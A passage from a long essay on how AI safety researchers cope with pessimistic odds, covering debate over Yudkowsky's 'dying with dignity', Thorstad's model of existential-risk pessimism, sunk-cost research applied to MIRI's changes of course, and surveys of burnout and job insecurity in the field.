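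The most defiant commenter used an obscenity to reject Yudkowsky's goal of dying with dignity. They said that this goal felt like giving up, whatever the logic, and that they wouldn't fight nearly as hard for it as for a wonderful future. They also didn't want to survive and remember having aimed for a dignified death. A critic of this reply described someone who devotes their life to building a time machine because the prize would be so large. The critic argued that this person should switch to a less ambitious project as the evidence against time travel mounts, and that refusing to lose heart only delays the switch.

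The MIRI colleague thought the defiance framing could make people lose touch with reality and the dignity framing could make them lose motivation, and suggested that people try each and keep whichever works. Comments on the post give this some support. One reader said the post had convinced them to start working on alignment, and another said they were going to go drinking. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure, though Ladish didn't know how common this was. For some people, hopelessness is a symptom of depression, which a different framing won't treat.

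A writer on equanimity went further and argued that people needn't redefine success. Many players enjoy survival games they are certain to lose, where only the timing is in doubt. The writer described thinking calmly about doom, without pushing it away or looking for reasons to hope, while still reasoning about how to prevent it. They linked this calm to meditation but admitted it might have been a fluke, since the account covers a single day. One reader preferred anger, which can unite people against a dangerous technology, but conceded that it also makes them reason worse.

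In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, written in late 2025, Yudkowsky described how he stays sane. He considers the character who goes mad as the world ends a cliché, and refuses to play it. He reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him. He also decides to stay sane, which in practice means not rehearsing the expectation that he will break down. He doubted that many people could copy any of this, and said that a problem with brain chemistry may need medication rather than clearer thinking. A reader objected that people whose lives have always depended on the world continuing may not know what a sane response would be, and that this is a greater danger than going visibly mad. The reply was to start with the plan of staying still and dying quietly, and replace it whenever they think of a better one.

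### Do low odds justify drastic acts?

Yudkowsky argued in his post against breaking ethical rules, even when disaster is so likely that there seems to be nothing left to lose. One commenter disagreed, saying that a cornered rat should always fight and that people should break ethical rules for even a one-in-100,000 improvement in the chance of survival. Most of those who replied agreed with Yudkowsky.

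One reason is that people are very bad at judging such small improvements, and often get even the direction wrong. It is also much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment. Many of the proposals would at best delay catastrophe by three to six years, after which almost everyone would probably die anyway. They would also damage the reputation of everyone else working on the problem, including people who might be able to use unexpected good luck.

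Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a drastic plan would raise it by one in 100,000 if it worked. If the plan failed, the scandal would set back the rest of the field and reduce the 1% chance by a hundredth, or one in 10,000. The possible loss is ten times the possible gain, so the plan would improve the odds only if it were more than about 91% likely to work. The figures are invented, but they show why people facing such low odds still have something to lose, since everything they hope to save depends on the chance that remains.

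Some critics suspected that people who claim to judge acts only by their results were really following ordinary moral rules, and talked about side effects to avoid saying so. There may be some truth in this. A person can also hold those rules for their own sake, and would then reject a drastic act whatever the odds. Ladish agreed that desperate plans are mostly stupid, but worried more that too few people were trying to make good ones. His critics thought a few reckless people could do more harm than many sensible people could do good, which seems right if a single disaster could discredit the field.

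### Does higher risk make the work more valuable?

The discussion so far covers how to keep working at poor odds, not whether the work is worth doing. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) showed that under some simple assumptions, a greater danger does not make the work more worthwhile, though many people assume it does.

His starting model, which he took from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century of human existence the same value v. In each century, including this one, there is the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1−r) multiplied by itself i times, so the expected value of the future is

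$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises from 1−r to 1−(1−f)r, an increase of fr. Humanity then has this century's value plus the future that follows it:

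$$v + \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = \frac{v}{r}$$

Multiplying the two gives the value of the work:

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

If the risk of catastrophe is the same every century, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low. A higher risk gives people more to prevent now, but it also makes whatever they save more likely to be lost later. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but the future it protects is worth only five centuries on average. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by one point, but the future is worth 50 centuries, so both reductions are worth half a century.

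If the work reduces the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, pessimism lowers its value. A one-point reduction is worth half a century when the risk is 2% and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

Thorstad tried several changes to the assumptions that might support the pessimist's case for reducing risk. Suppose the next century is worth twice as much as this one, the century after that three times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half of the present century's value if the risk is 20% per century, and five times its value if the risk is 2%. In another version, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value at 20% risk. In these versions too, the work is worth less when the future is more dangerous.

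The work still has value, since v is the value of a whole century for all of humanity. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty.

### If the danger passes

The best reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when its technology is powerful enough to destroy it but it hasn't yet learned to manage the danger. If people get through this period, the risk could fall sharply and stay low, in which case surviving now would secure a very long future.

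Suppose the high risk r lasts for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level. Write S for the value of the safe future after that. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r(1-r)^{N-1}S$$

The first part is never worth more than one century. Nearly all of any large value must come from the second, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. With a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth this many centuries:

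| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Even if the risk fell from 20% to 1%, the work would be worth less than the value of two centuries.

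Thorstad doubts that this will happen. Humanity may become wiser, but he thinks the changes people point to are far too small. Uniting all countries, for instance, would leave decision-makers with at most about 20 times as many people to protect as some large countries have now. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology drives the main risks, and safety technology can be dangerous too. A device that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

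Thorstad set aside the possibility that matters most to AI safety researchers, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. A well-aligned superintelligence might manage every later risk, and on short timelines it could arrive within years. The dangerous period would then last less than a century. With a later risk of 0.1%, the example above would give a value of 20 centuries. But the idea usually involves putting civilisation under the control of a single system, and Taylor and MacAskill counted extreme concentration of power among the ways to lose most of the future's value. Safety researchers who rely on astronomical stakes therefore have to argue that AI is the greatest danger and would also provide lasting protection from later risks. That could be true, but a high estimate of the risk is not enough to show it.

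Even if the danger does pass within a century, whether pessimism makes the work more valuable depends on how effort reduces the risk. If survival is equally valuable in both cases, removing a tenth of the risk adds 5 percentage points to the chance of survival when the risk is 50% and 9.9 when it is 99%, so pessimism roughly doubles the work's value. But a project that doubles the odds of survival adds 17 points at a 50% risk and only one at 99%. Removing a tenth of a 99% risk would multiply the chance of survival by about 11, which sounds much harder than raising it from 50% to 55%. So someone who believes catastrophe is nearly certain should probably expect their work to do less good than a moderate pessimist should expect of theirs.

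It is also unclear how small the chance of success can get before the argument breaks down. In the puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and makes a threat so terrible that even a tiny chance of its being real seems to justify paying. Speyer worries that extreme pessimists end up in the same position, acting on a tiny chance of a wonderful future instead of a terrible threat. But small probabilities are often worth acting on. Speyer puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in a hundred million, and still thinks people should wear seatbelts.

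A safety researcher's chance of making a difference may be much larger than that. Suppose the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in the field raise the chance of survival from 1% to 2%. Each person's average share of that increase is about one in 110,000. With eight billion people alive, that is about 70,000 lives saved per researcher in expectation, without counting anyone born later. If the field achieves only a thousandth of that increase, the average is about 70 lives. That would still be a good use of a career, though a career in global health might well match it.

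## Sunk costs: experiments and decisions to change course

A career in AI safety can be worthwhile even when the current project isn't. A researcher who has spent two years on a method, and now doubts that it will be ready in time, must decide whether to finish it. Those two years are a sunk cost, meaning time, money or effort that no present choice can recover, so they aren't a reason to finish or to stop. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it.

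### Theatre tickets and radar planes

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the most famous field test, in which the researchers had a university box office sell season theatre tickets to the first 60 buyers at randomly assigned prices of $15, $13 or $8. They excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted the ticket stubs of the other 54. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Everyone could see the same plays, so the difference suggests that people were still trying to get their money's worth. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

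This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the larger discount had no more effect than the smaller one. Arkes and Blumer also used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided test, neither comparison would have been statistically significant.

Their questionnaires produced much bigger differences. In one, students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival started selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last tenth of the budget anyway. Other students imagined that the airline had spent nothing and that an employee was proposing to develop such a plane for $1 million. Only 10 of 60 approved the proposal.

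The gap between 85% and 17% probably overstates the error, because the last million buys more in the first story, where most of the work is already done. Arkes and Blumer worried that students in the second group were rejecting a cheap, inferior plane, so they raised its budget to $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 chose to spend the money. But the company then has to pay ten times as much to get a finished plane as in the first story, so a student could reasonably treat the two offers differently without caring about the money already spent.

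Another of their scenarios avoids this problem. The owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 and can buy a bankrupt competitor's superior press for $10,000. When the owner had spent the $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% of students said they would buy the press. When the owner had spent it on a new press, only 53% said they would, although the competitor's press offered the same percentage improvement. Some who refused said they already had a good press that had cost a lot. A researcher who has spent a year building a set of tests by hand might be similarly reluctant to replace it with a better one that AI produced in a week.

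Spending may also distort forecasts. Students who had already put money into the radar plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success, and those who hadn't gave it 34%. But a better forecast may not remove the sunk cost effect. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some participants a project's exact chance of success, and those participants still showed the effect.

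In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, as Arkes and Blumer describe it, business students who felt responsible for an investment that had done badly then put more money into it than students whose investment had done well put into theirs. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. The finding has not held up well. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the study with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat Staw's work, lists a 2022 replication with mixed results. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

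### How strong the effect is

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 comparisons from studies published between 1976 and 2013. The average effect was half a standard deviation, which means that a typical person with a large sunk cost favoured the option they had paid for more strongly than about 69% of people with little or no sunk cost. The effect was 0.58 standard deviations for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about putting more into an unfinished project, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

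Results varied widely between studies. In a large field experiment in Zambia, for example, people who had paid more for a water purifier didn't use it more. The sunk cost effect seemed to fade with time for things people had already bought, as it did in the theatre study, but it seemed stronger for unfinished projects when the decisions were far apart in time. If the same is true of research, the effect would be stronger in a long doctorate than in a short project.

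Roth and colleagues looked only at money, but researchers have mostly spent time and effort. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested both time and money with 821 American adults. Participants imagined entering an invention competition with either a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump, after learning that the previous year's winner had worked on a rocket engine. Some had already invested time or money in the engine, but finishing either invention would take the same further resources, which makes this a better-controlled test than the radar plane scenario.

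| Imagined project | Chose it after investing | Chose it without investing |
|---|---|---|
| Radar plane, own company (money) | 85% | 17% |
| Radar plane, someone else's company (money) | 64% | 5% |
| Rocket engine (money) | 31% | 11% |
| Rocket engine (time) | 35% | 7% |

People who had already spent time on the engine were about five times as likely to choose it, yet about two-thirds of them still switched to the pump. The earlier study that Petrov and colleagues were repeating had found no effect of time in this scenario. Petrov and colleagues also asked participants to choose between two tickets for the same evening, and in that choice time already spent mattered much less than money already spent. So sunk time can clearly affect a choice between projects, but how much depends on the situation.

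Mental effort can have a similar effect. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online to solve arithmetic problems that advanced imaginary projects. Each project had a stated chance of success, and participants expected a small payment for some of the successful ones. Some projects turned out to need a second problem, and participants were more willing to solve it than to solve the only problem in a new project with the same difficulty and odds. Earlier studies of effort had mixed results, and this one couldn't fully separate the effect of effort from that of time. The arithmetic also took only seconds, so the results are weak evidence about how people feel after three years of research.

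Some evidence comes from professionals with real money at stake. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions*, the finance researcher Guenzel found that sunk costs affected whether public companies sold businesses they had acquired.

None of these experiments tested AI safety researchers. Many researchers in the field know about sunk costs, but that may not help much. Arkes and Blumer gave their question about two ski trips to 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that term, and a third chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more. The proportion was about the same among psychology students. Roth and colleagues also found that training in economics did not reliably protect people from the sunk cost effect.

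An outside opinion may help more. As the table shows, fewer students wanted to finish the radar plane when it belonged to someone else's company, though most still did. *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making* (Mattei, 2026) argues that people persist largely to protect their reputations and relationships, and reports that the sunk-cost effect faded when they had no audience or obligations. AI safety is such a small field that a researcher's audience often includes future employers and funders, so the pressure to persist could be considerable. A colleague with no stake in the project would be a better adviser than a co-author.

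### When past work is a good reason to continue

In an example with invented numbers, a doctoral student has two years left on a thesis. The thesis will be worth 10 units of good if the student finishes it before AI arrives, and nothing otherwise. The student could instead leave for a six-month project worth 4 units, with a 90% chance that AI won't arrive first.

If the chance of having two more years is 50%, the thesis is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 units in expectation and the project is worth 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so the student should continue. If the chance is 30%, the thesis is worth only 3, so the student should switch. The two options are equal at 36%. The calculation is the same whether the student has already spent one year on the thesis or six.

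The calculation leaves out whatever the student could do after the shorter project, and including it favours switching. A second six-month project worth 2 units, with a 75% chance of being finished in time, would add 1.5 units. Leaving would then be worth 5.1 units, compared with 5 for finishing the thesis. A student who can expect a series of useful short projects needs a much better reason to stay than a student with a single offer.

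Past work matters if it reduces the work that remains. Suppose the whole thesis takes four years and the chance of having four years is 25%. Starting it today would be worth 2.5 units, less than the short project. But someone who is halfway through and has a 50% chance of having two more years can be right to finish it. It is therefore better to ask whether the project would be worth taking over if a stranger had left it in its present state than to ask "Would I start this today?", which ignores the work already done.

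That question still leaves out the skills the student has gained. After two years, the student may be one of the few people who can finish this thesis well, which raises the value of finishing it. Skills that are just as useful on the shorter project don't favour either choice.

The student also has to watch for bias in the forecast. If attachment to the thesis raised the student's estimate of the chance of having two years by seven percentage points, as much as in the radar-plane study, a 30% chance would look like 37%. The thesis would then seem worth 3.7 units, just enough to justify staying. Nobody knows whether attachment to a project affects forecasts about AI in this way, but a student so close to the threshold should ask someone else for the estimate.

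### Can it be rational to honour a sunk cost?

A reputation for finishing is valuable because funders and collaborators prefer to support people who don't leave halfway through. Protecting it is a reason to continue based on future benefits, even though it feels like loyalty to the past. Like other career capital, a reputation is worth less when timelines are short. If finishing the thesis would add 2 units to the student's later work, but the student has only a 20% chance of having time for that work, the expected gain is 0.4 units. With a 30% chance of having two years, the thesis is then worth 3.4 units, which still isn't enough.

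People who tend to give up too easily have another reason to count past effort in favour of continuing: it can stop them from quitting over a passing mood. Most long projects look hopeless for months at some point, and someone who reconsidered each time might never finish anything. A person who buys a season ticket to make themselves go to the theatre is using the sunk-cost effect deliberately. This habit works best when the doubts come from fatigue or boredom, and it works badly when the project has become less useful, because the person ignores that too.

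A past decision may also be informative. The student presumably chose the thesis for good reasons and may have forgotten some of them, which is a reason to reread the original research proposal before quitting. Rereading it is less helpful if the student chose the topic when AI seemed 20 years away, because the main reason for the choice no longer applies.

Finally, some people want their past efforts to have led to something, for their own sake or for the sake of those who helped them. It isn't irrational to care how one's life turns out. A student can reasonably finish a thesis for this reason, as long as they recognise that they are doing it for themselves and don't count it as reducing risk.

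### MIRI's change of course

MIRI has changed direction several times. It began in 2000, aiming to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, and in 2017 it started a programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 it announced that this programme had largely failed. After two years of looking for a better plan, it made policy and communications its priorities in 2023, and explained the decision in its 2024 strategy update.

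MIRI gave two main reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, because the field had made little progress compared with what was needed. It had also become more hopeful about governments. ChatGPT had started a public discussion, leading AI scientists had warned of extinction, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* had been the magazine's most-read page for a week. The US Senate majority leader had opened a Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but that everything else was even less likely to.

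These reasons concern what each plan could still achieve. MIRI didn't argue in the update that two decades of research obliged it to continue. Short timelines were only part of the explanation. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence, long enough for a doctorate and several years of work afterward. They seem to have been more discouraged by how far the field was from a solution.

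One person at MIRI disagreed in the update itself, accepting a short-term push on policy but arguing that MIRI was best at research and that research should remain a substantial part of its work. They wanted more technical research that regulators could use, such as work on safety standards, and expected to achieve more by persuading AI companies and academics than by seeking major regulation within three years. On this argument, past research matters because it built skill, which is a legitimate reason to continue. A reader worried that MIRI had hired people for their technical knowledge and that campaigning might need different abilities. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

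Changing course was also a financial risk. When MIRI held a fundraiser in late 2025, its first in six years, it didn't know how many of its former donors would pay for policy and communications. By then its leaders had published a bestselling book, and some members of Congress had told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but there was still no international agreement. Nobody knows what the same people would have achieved if they had stayed with research, so the case is evidence that an organisation can abandon a long investment, but weaker evidence that MIRI was right to do it.

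An employee who defended MIRI's record during the fundraiser, speaking personally, said that the research push around 2020 had produced essentially nothing but had still been the right bet. That can be true, since a project with a small chance of a huge benefit will usually fail. But people would also say this to avoid admitting a mistake. Telling the difference requires comparing the result with odds written down beforehand, which outsiders can't easily do because MIRI has kept much of its research private.

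### Are defences of long-term research motivated reasoning?

Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to promote mathematical alignment research, came to think timelines were too short for it to have much effect. One defender of this research called that conclusion premature. Many experiments on current models study problems that theorists identified years earlier, so theory can be useful before it is complete. If governments slow AI down, theorists will have more time than the forecasts suggest. Methods that work on the first human-level systems may also fail on much more capable ones, in which case theory could matter a decade or two later.

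The same person argued that mathematical research takes little away from the rest of the field. Many people who are good at it wouldn't be nearly as good at experiments on language models, and money was no longer so scarce that funding one kind of work meant underfunding the other. This person also thought mathematical research was less likely than most safety research to help companies build more powerful AI. A reader who otherwise agreed wasn't sure about this last point, and had held back several theoretical ideas for over a year because they might make AI more capable.

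The argument about governments fits MIRI's new strategy well. MIRI doubted that technical research would succeed unless policy gave it more time, so success in policy would make its old work more valuable. A defender who counts on a pause should estimate the probability of one.

Critics who suspected motivated reasoning in Nesov's case for unfinished theory could suspect it in these arguments too. The suspicion is reasonable, given that people in the sunk-cost experiments became more optimistic about projects they had paid for. But people who think theory is valuable are also more likely to become theorists, so their investment may result from their belief. The suspicion applies equally to experimenters who are sure that only experiments matter and to campaigners who are sure that only policy does. It is a reason to give less weight to researchers' own estimates of their projects' value,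 but it doesn't show that any of the arguments above are wrong.

A more useful test is to ask what would change the researcher's mind. A theorist might say in advance that they will change course if the chance of having five more years falls below 20%, or if AI can reproduce their last paper unaided. If either happens and they immediately find a new reason to continue, the critics have a much stronger case. Reasons that keep changing while the plan stays the same are also a warning sign, though a few projects are useful on every timeline.

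People can be just as attached to a conclusion as to a project. A critical reviewer of MIRI's book complained that its conclusions hadn't changed since 2008, even though today's AI is very different from the systems imagined then. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how the AI was built. Whoever is right, giving up an old plan doesn't prove that someone has reconsidered the beliefs behind it.

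### Switching too often

A researcher who is afraid of sunk costs can make the opposite mistake and drop good work at each alarming forecast. In experiments with managers who develop new products, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish between persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one too early. These two kinds of past failure had different effects on how long managers persisted with the next project. A researcher who once stayed too long with a doomed project should therefore be careful about drawing only one lesson from it.

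Unfinished projects rarely do much good, so someone who changes direction every few months may achieve less than someone who sticks with a mediocre plan. The student in the example can avoid overreacting by working out the threshold before the next forecast comes out. A fall from 50% to 45% in the chance of having two years might be frightening, but 45% is still well above the 36% threshold.

If a forecast lowers the estimate below the threshold, the student can usually wait a few weeks to see whether it holds up to criticism. Waiting a month might lower the short project's chance of being in time from 90% to 87%, a loss of about 0.1 units. Leaving because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong, when the true chance of having two years is still 50%, loses 1.4 units, and universities don't always take people back. But a student who has waited three months for one more forecast is probably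 just putting off the decision.

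## Surveys of strain and tests of what relieves it

Exhausted people are poor judges of whether to wait, switch or carry on, and they get less done whichever they choose. Spencer Greenberg, the founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, ran a survey with his team to find out how common strain is among people working on existential risk and other problems that effective altruists consider especially important. He described the results to Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in July 2026.

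The number of people who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent ticked six items on a list of psychological problems.

| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Being unable to switch off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% |
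| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Feelings of guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Feeling lonely or isolated | 32% |
| Feeling hopeless or depressed | 29% |
| Trouble in relationships with other people | 28% |
| Fear of dying or of losing loved ones | 22% |

People with imposter syndrome secretly fear that they aren't good enough for their position. Burnout can mean anything from losing motivation to feeling too stressed to function, as Greenberg pointed out, so two people who ticked "burnout" may have had quite different problems.

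Of the respondents, 52% said these problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg's explanation is that work can be a serious strain without causing either disorder. One respondent, for example, wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough", which is a miserable way to live but not necessarily a sign of illness.

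One writer asked an AI model to estimate from the survey how much work the AI safety field loses. Its estimate was 6–7%, with a plausible range of 3–13%. On McAleese's count of about 1,100 people in the field, that equals the work of roughly 70 people. The writer had only skimmed the calculation but suspected that the real loss was larger. A reader objected that the belief causing people's anxiety also makes them change careers and work hard, so relieving the anxiety might not recover all of the lost work.

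### How much the survey can show

Rodriguez (2026) put the sample at about 80 people. That gives each percentage a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the order of the five most common problems is unreliable.

Self-selection could distort the figures much more. Suppose 400 people saw the invitation and 80 replied, 47 of whom reported burnout. The survey would show a burnout rate of 59%, but if none of the other 320 people were burnt out, the true rate would be 12%. The true rate could also be higher than 59%, because people with severe burnout may be less likely to reply.

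The published percentages also combine AI safety with animal welfare and other causes, so they don't show whether AI safety researchers are more or less strained than the average respondent. Someone who works on factory farming, for example, may be distressed by suffering that is happening now, and doesn't have to worry about when a catastrophe will arrive.

A couple of respondents complained that the survey asked how hard the work had been on their mental health without letting them answer that it had helped. At least one of them had a serious problem with hopelessness until they started working on AI safety. Other respondents said doing something, even something small, was easier to bear than dread. These people chose to start the work and to stay in it, so their experience doesn't show that it would help a randomly chosen anxious person.

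A much larger survey had more positive results. Wise, Low and Darnell (2025), in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, report that most respondents to a 2022 survey of effective altruists thought involvement in the movement had been neutral or good for their mental health. The results would mostly miss people who left because of bad experiences. If a great many had left for that reason, the long-standing members who remained would probably report better effects than newcomers, but Low pointed out that newcomers' answers were slightly more positive.

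People may also be bad at judging how their own choices affect them. One reader suspected that most smokers would say smoking is good for their mental health. The survey was also about belonging to a movement, which gives people friends and a sense of purpose, rather than about having a job preventing catastrophe.

### The comparison with academia

Readers of Greenberg's results disagreed about their cause. One thought many of the rates looked similar to those for early-career academics, who are also young and ambitious, work long hours, compete for status and struggle to keep work out of their evenings. This reader suspected that people in AI safety prefer to blame the seriousness of the subject because doing so flatters them. If the cause is ordinary overwork, universities have already tried many of the possible remedies.

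Another reader drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that academia pays poorly and produces more doctorates than jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as anxious and lonely, something else must be affecting them, and the obvious candidate is thinking about catastrophe every day. The reader added that universities have known about their problem for decades without solving it, so they may have few remedies to offer.

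Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, combined 16 studies of 23,469 doctoral students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. From nine studies of 15,626 students, they estimated that 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety. The 17% can't be compared closely with the 54% in Greenberg's survey, because it counts students who scored above a cutoff on a screening test, while Greenberg's respondents ticked "anxiety or worry" on a list. Very few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to have an anxiety disorder, which is a more comparable finding. On that measure, they may be doing better than doctoral students.

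Estimates for doctoral students also vary widely, so whether AI safety looks better or worse than academia can depend on which estimate is used. Depression rates ranged from 10% to 47% in the studies that Satinsky and colleagues combined. *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, a later study of about 1,225 students, found that 57% scored above the cutoff for moderate to severe depression.

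Satinsky and colleagues conclude that doctoral students fare worse than other young adults, though they also report that screening tests find about twice as many cases of depression as structured interviews do. Halving the 24% of doctoral students who screened positive gives 12%, slightly below the 13% and 15% they quote for major depression among young Americans. The evidence is therefore less clear than the 24% suggests, but doctoral students could well be worse off, because the rates for young Americans cover a whole year and the screening tests cover only a week or two.

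Swedish prescription records cover every doctoral student in the country, so they avoid the problem of who chooses to answer a survey. Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of PhD studies on mental health*, found that before starting a doctorate, future students used psychiatric medication at about the same rate as similar people with master's degrees. The rate then rose until the fifth year, when it was 40% higher than before the doctorate, according to their working paper, and fell after that. A 40% rise could mean going from 5% of students to 7%.

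The working paper also found that the students used less medication than similar people in the general population. So a doctorate may damage people's mental health and still leave it better than average. The same could be true of AI safety work, but a survey taken at a single moment can't show it. Prescription records miss people who never see a doctor, however, and most of Greenberg's respondents would probably not appear in them.

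Keloharju, Knupfer and colleagues also used Swedish medical records in *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (2024). They criticise earlier research on doctoral students for relying on small, mixed samples without a suitable comparison group. Greenberg's survey has the same weaknesses.

### Short contracts and scarce jobs

The claim that AI safety lacks academia's job insecurity is doubtful. Many people enter the field through fellowships that last a few months, then apply for an extension, a grant or another fellowship. People who run these programmes expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Many of the places are short or part-time, and some fellows already have a job or a doctoral place to return to, but the field still can't have permanent posts for most of them.

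*Where do AI safety fellows go?* analyses online profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine of the more advanced fellowships. About a fifth (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one afterwards, although all nine could in principle lead straight to a job. A reader compared this to students doing several internships, which is fair when the second fellowship teaches something new. Around 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, according to a quick estimate made partly with AI tools. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who left the field may be less likely to list a fellowship. The estimate also doesn't separate people with secure jobs from people moving between temporary ones.

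MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, contacted 18 people about five months after they finished an extended stay in 2024. Six were doing independent research, four were working on doctorates, and three had no job. None of those who had planned to join a leading AI company's safety team had clearly done so. In an earlier survey at the end of the stay, between 30% and 50% of respondents mentioned worries about funding and stability, and most of those considering independent research worried about its stability. These are tiny samples from one programme, but MATS is among the most prestigious such programmes, and people from less selective ones may have had more difficulty.

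In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising people out and that AI was making this worse by raising the standard for human applicants. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small personal project, counted 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising in June. Only about four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers. A new graduate reading those advertisements would have had good reason to worry, although the count leaves out the big AI companies and the many posts that organisations fill without advertising.

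Job insecurity matters more when timelines are short. Someone who spends one month in four applying for the next position might accept this at the start of a 40-year career, but a person who expects to have only three useful years would lose nine months of them. The two possible causes of the strain may therefore reinforce each other, since a gap between contracts is more frightening to someone who thinks there is little time left.

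### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Finding out whether the subject or the working conditions cause the strain would require comparing safety researchers with other machine-learning researchers, and dividing each group into people with permanent jobs and people on short contracts. The four resulting groups would need to be similar in age, hours and seniority. If burnout affected 60% of people on short contracts and 40% of those in permanent jobs, whatever they studied, job insecurity would be the better explanation. The subject would be the better explanation if the 60% rate were found among safety researchers and the 40% rate among the others, whatever their contracts.

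Even then, anxious people might be more likely to choose AI safety. The Swedish researchers could account for this kind of problem because they had records from before the students began. A study of AI safety could survey applicants to a fellowship, then follow both those who got in and those who narrowly missed out, including anyone who later left the field. Wise and colleagues knew of nobody who had compared effective altruists with similar people outside the movement, and one of them suggested environmentalists or animal advocates as comparison groups.

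The 2022 survey found no significant difference in reported effects between people who focused on the long-term future, as most people worried about existential risk do, and those who focused on present problems such as poverty. This is weak evidence that thinking about extinction isn't very bad for people. But the survey predates most of the alarm about short timelines, and many people in the first group didn't work on AI.

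The forecasts published in November 2026 make a better test possible. Greenberg's team collected its answers before METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, and Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, opened a broader survey in February. Anyone who questioned the same people again this winter could see whether strain had risen among those whose jobs hadn't changed. Insecure contracts couldn't easily explain such a rise. The effect of shorter timelines would be hard to separate from that of other bad news in the same period, but the comparison would still be more informative than another one-off survey of volunteers.

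### Rest when time is short

Greenberg compares people who work on existential risk to Olympic athletes, who rest because they want to win. He thinks fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action but harms their health and their work if it lasts for months. Therapists told Rodriguez about patients who work intensely, crash and then do it again.

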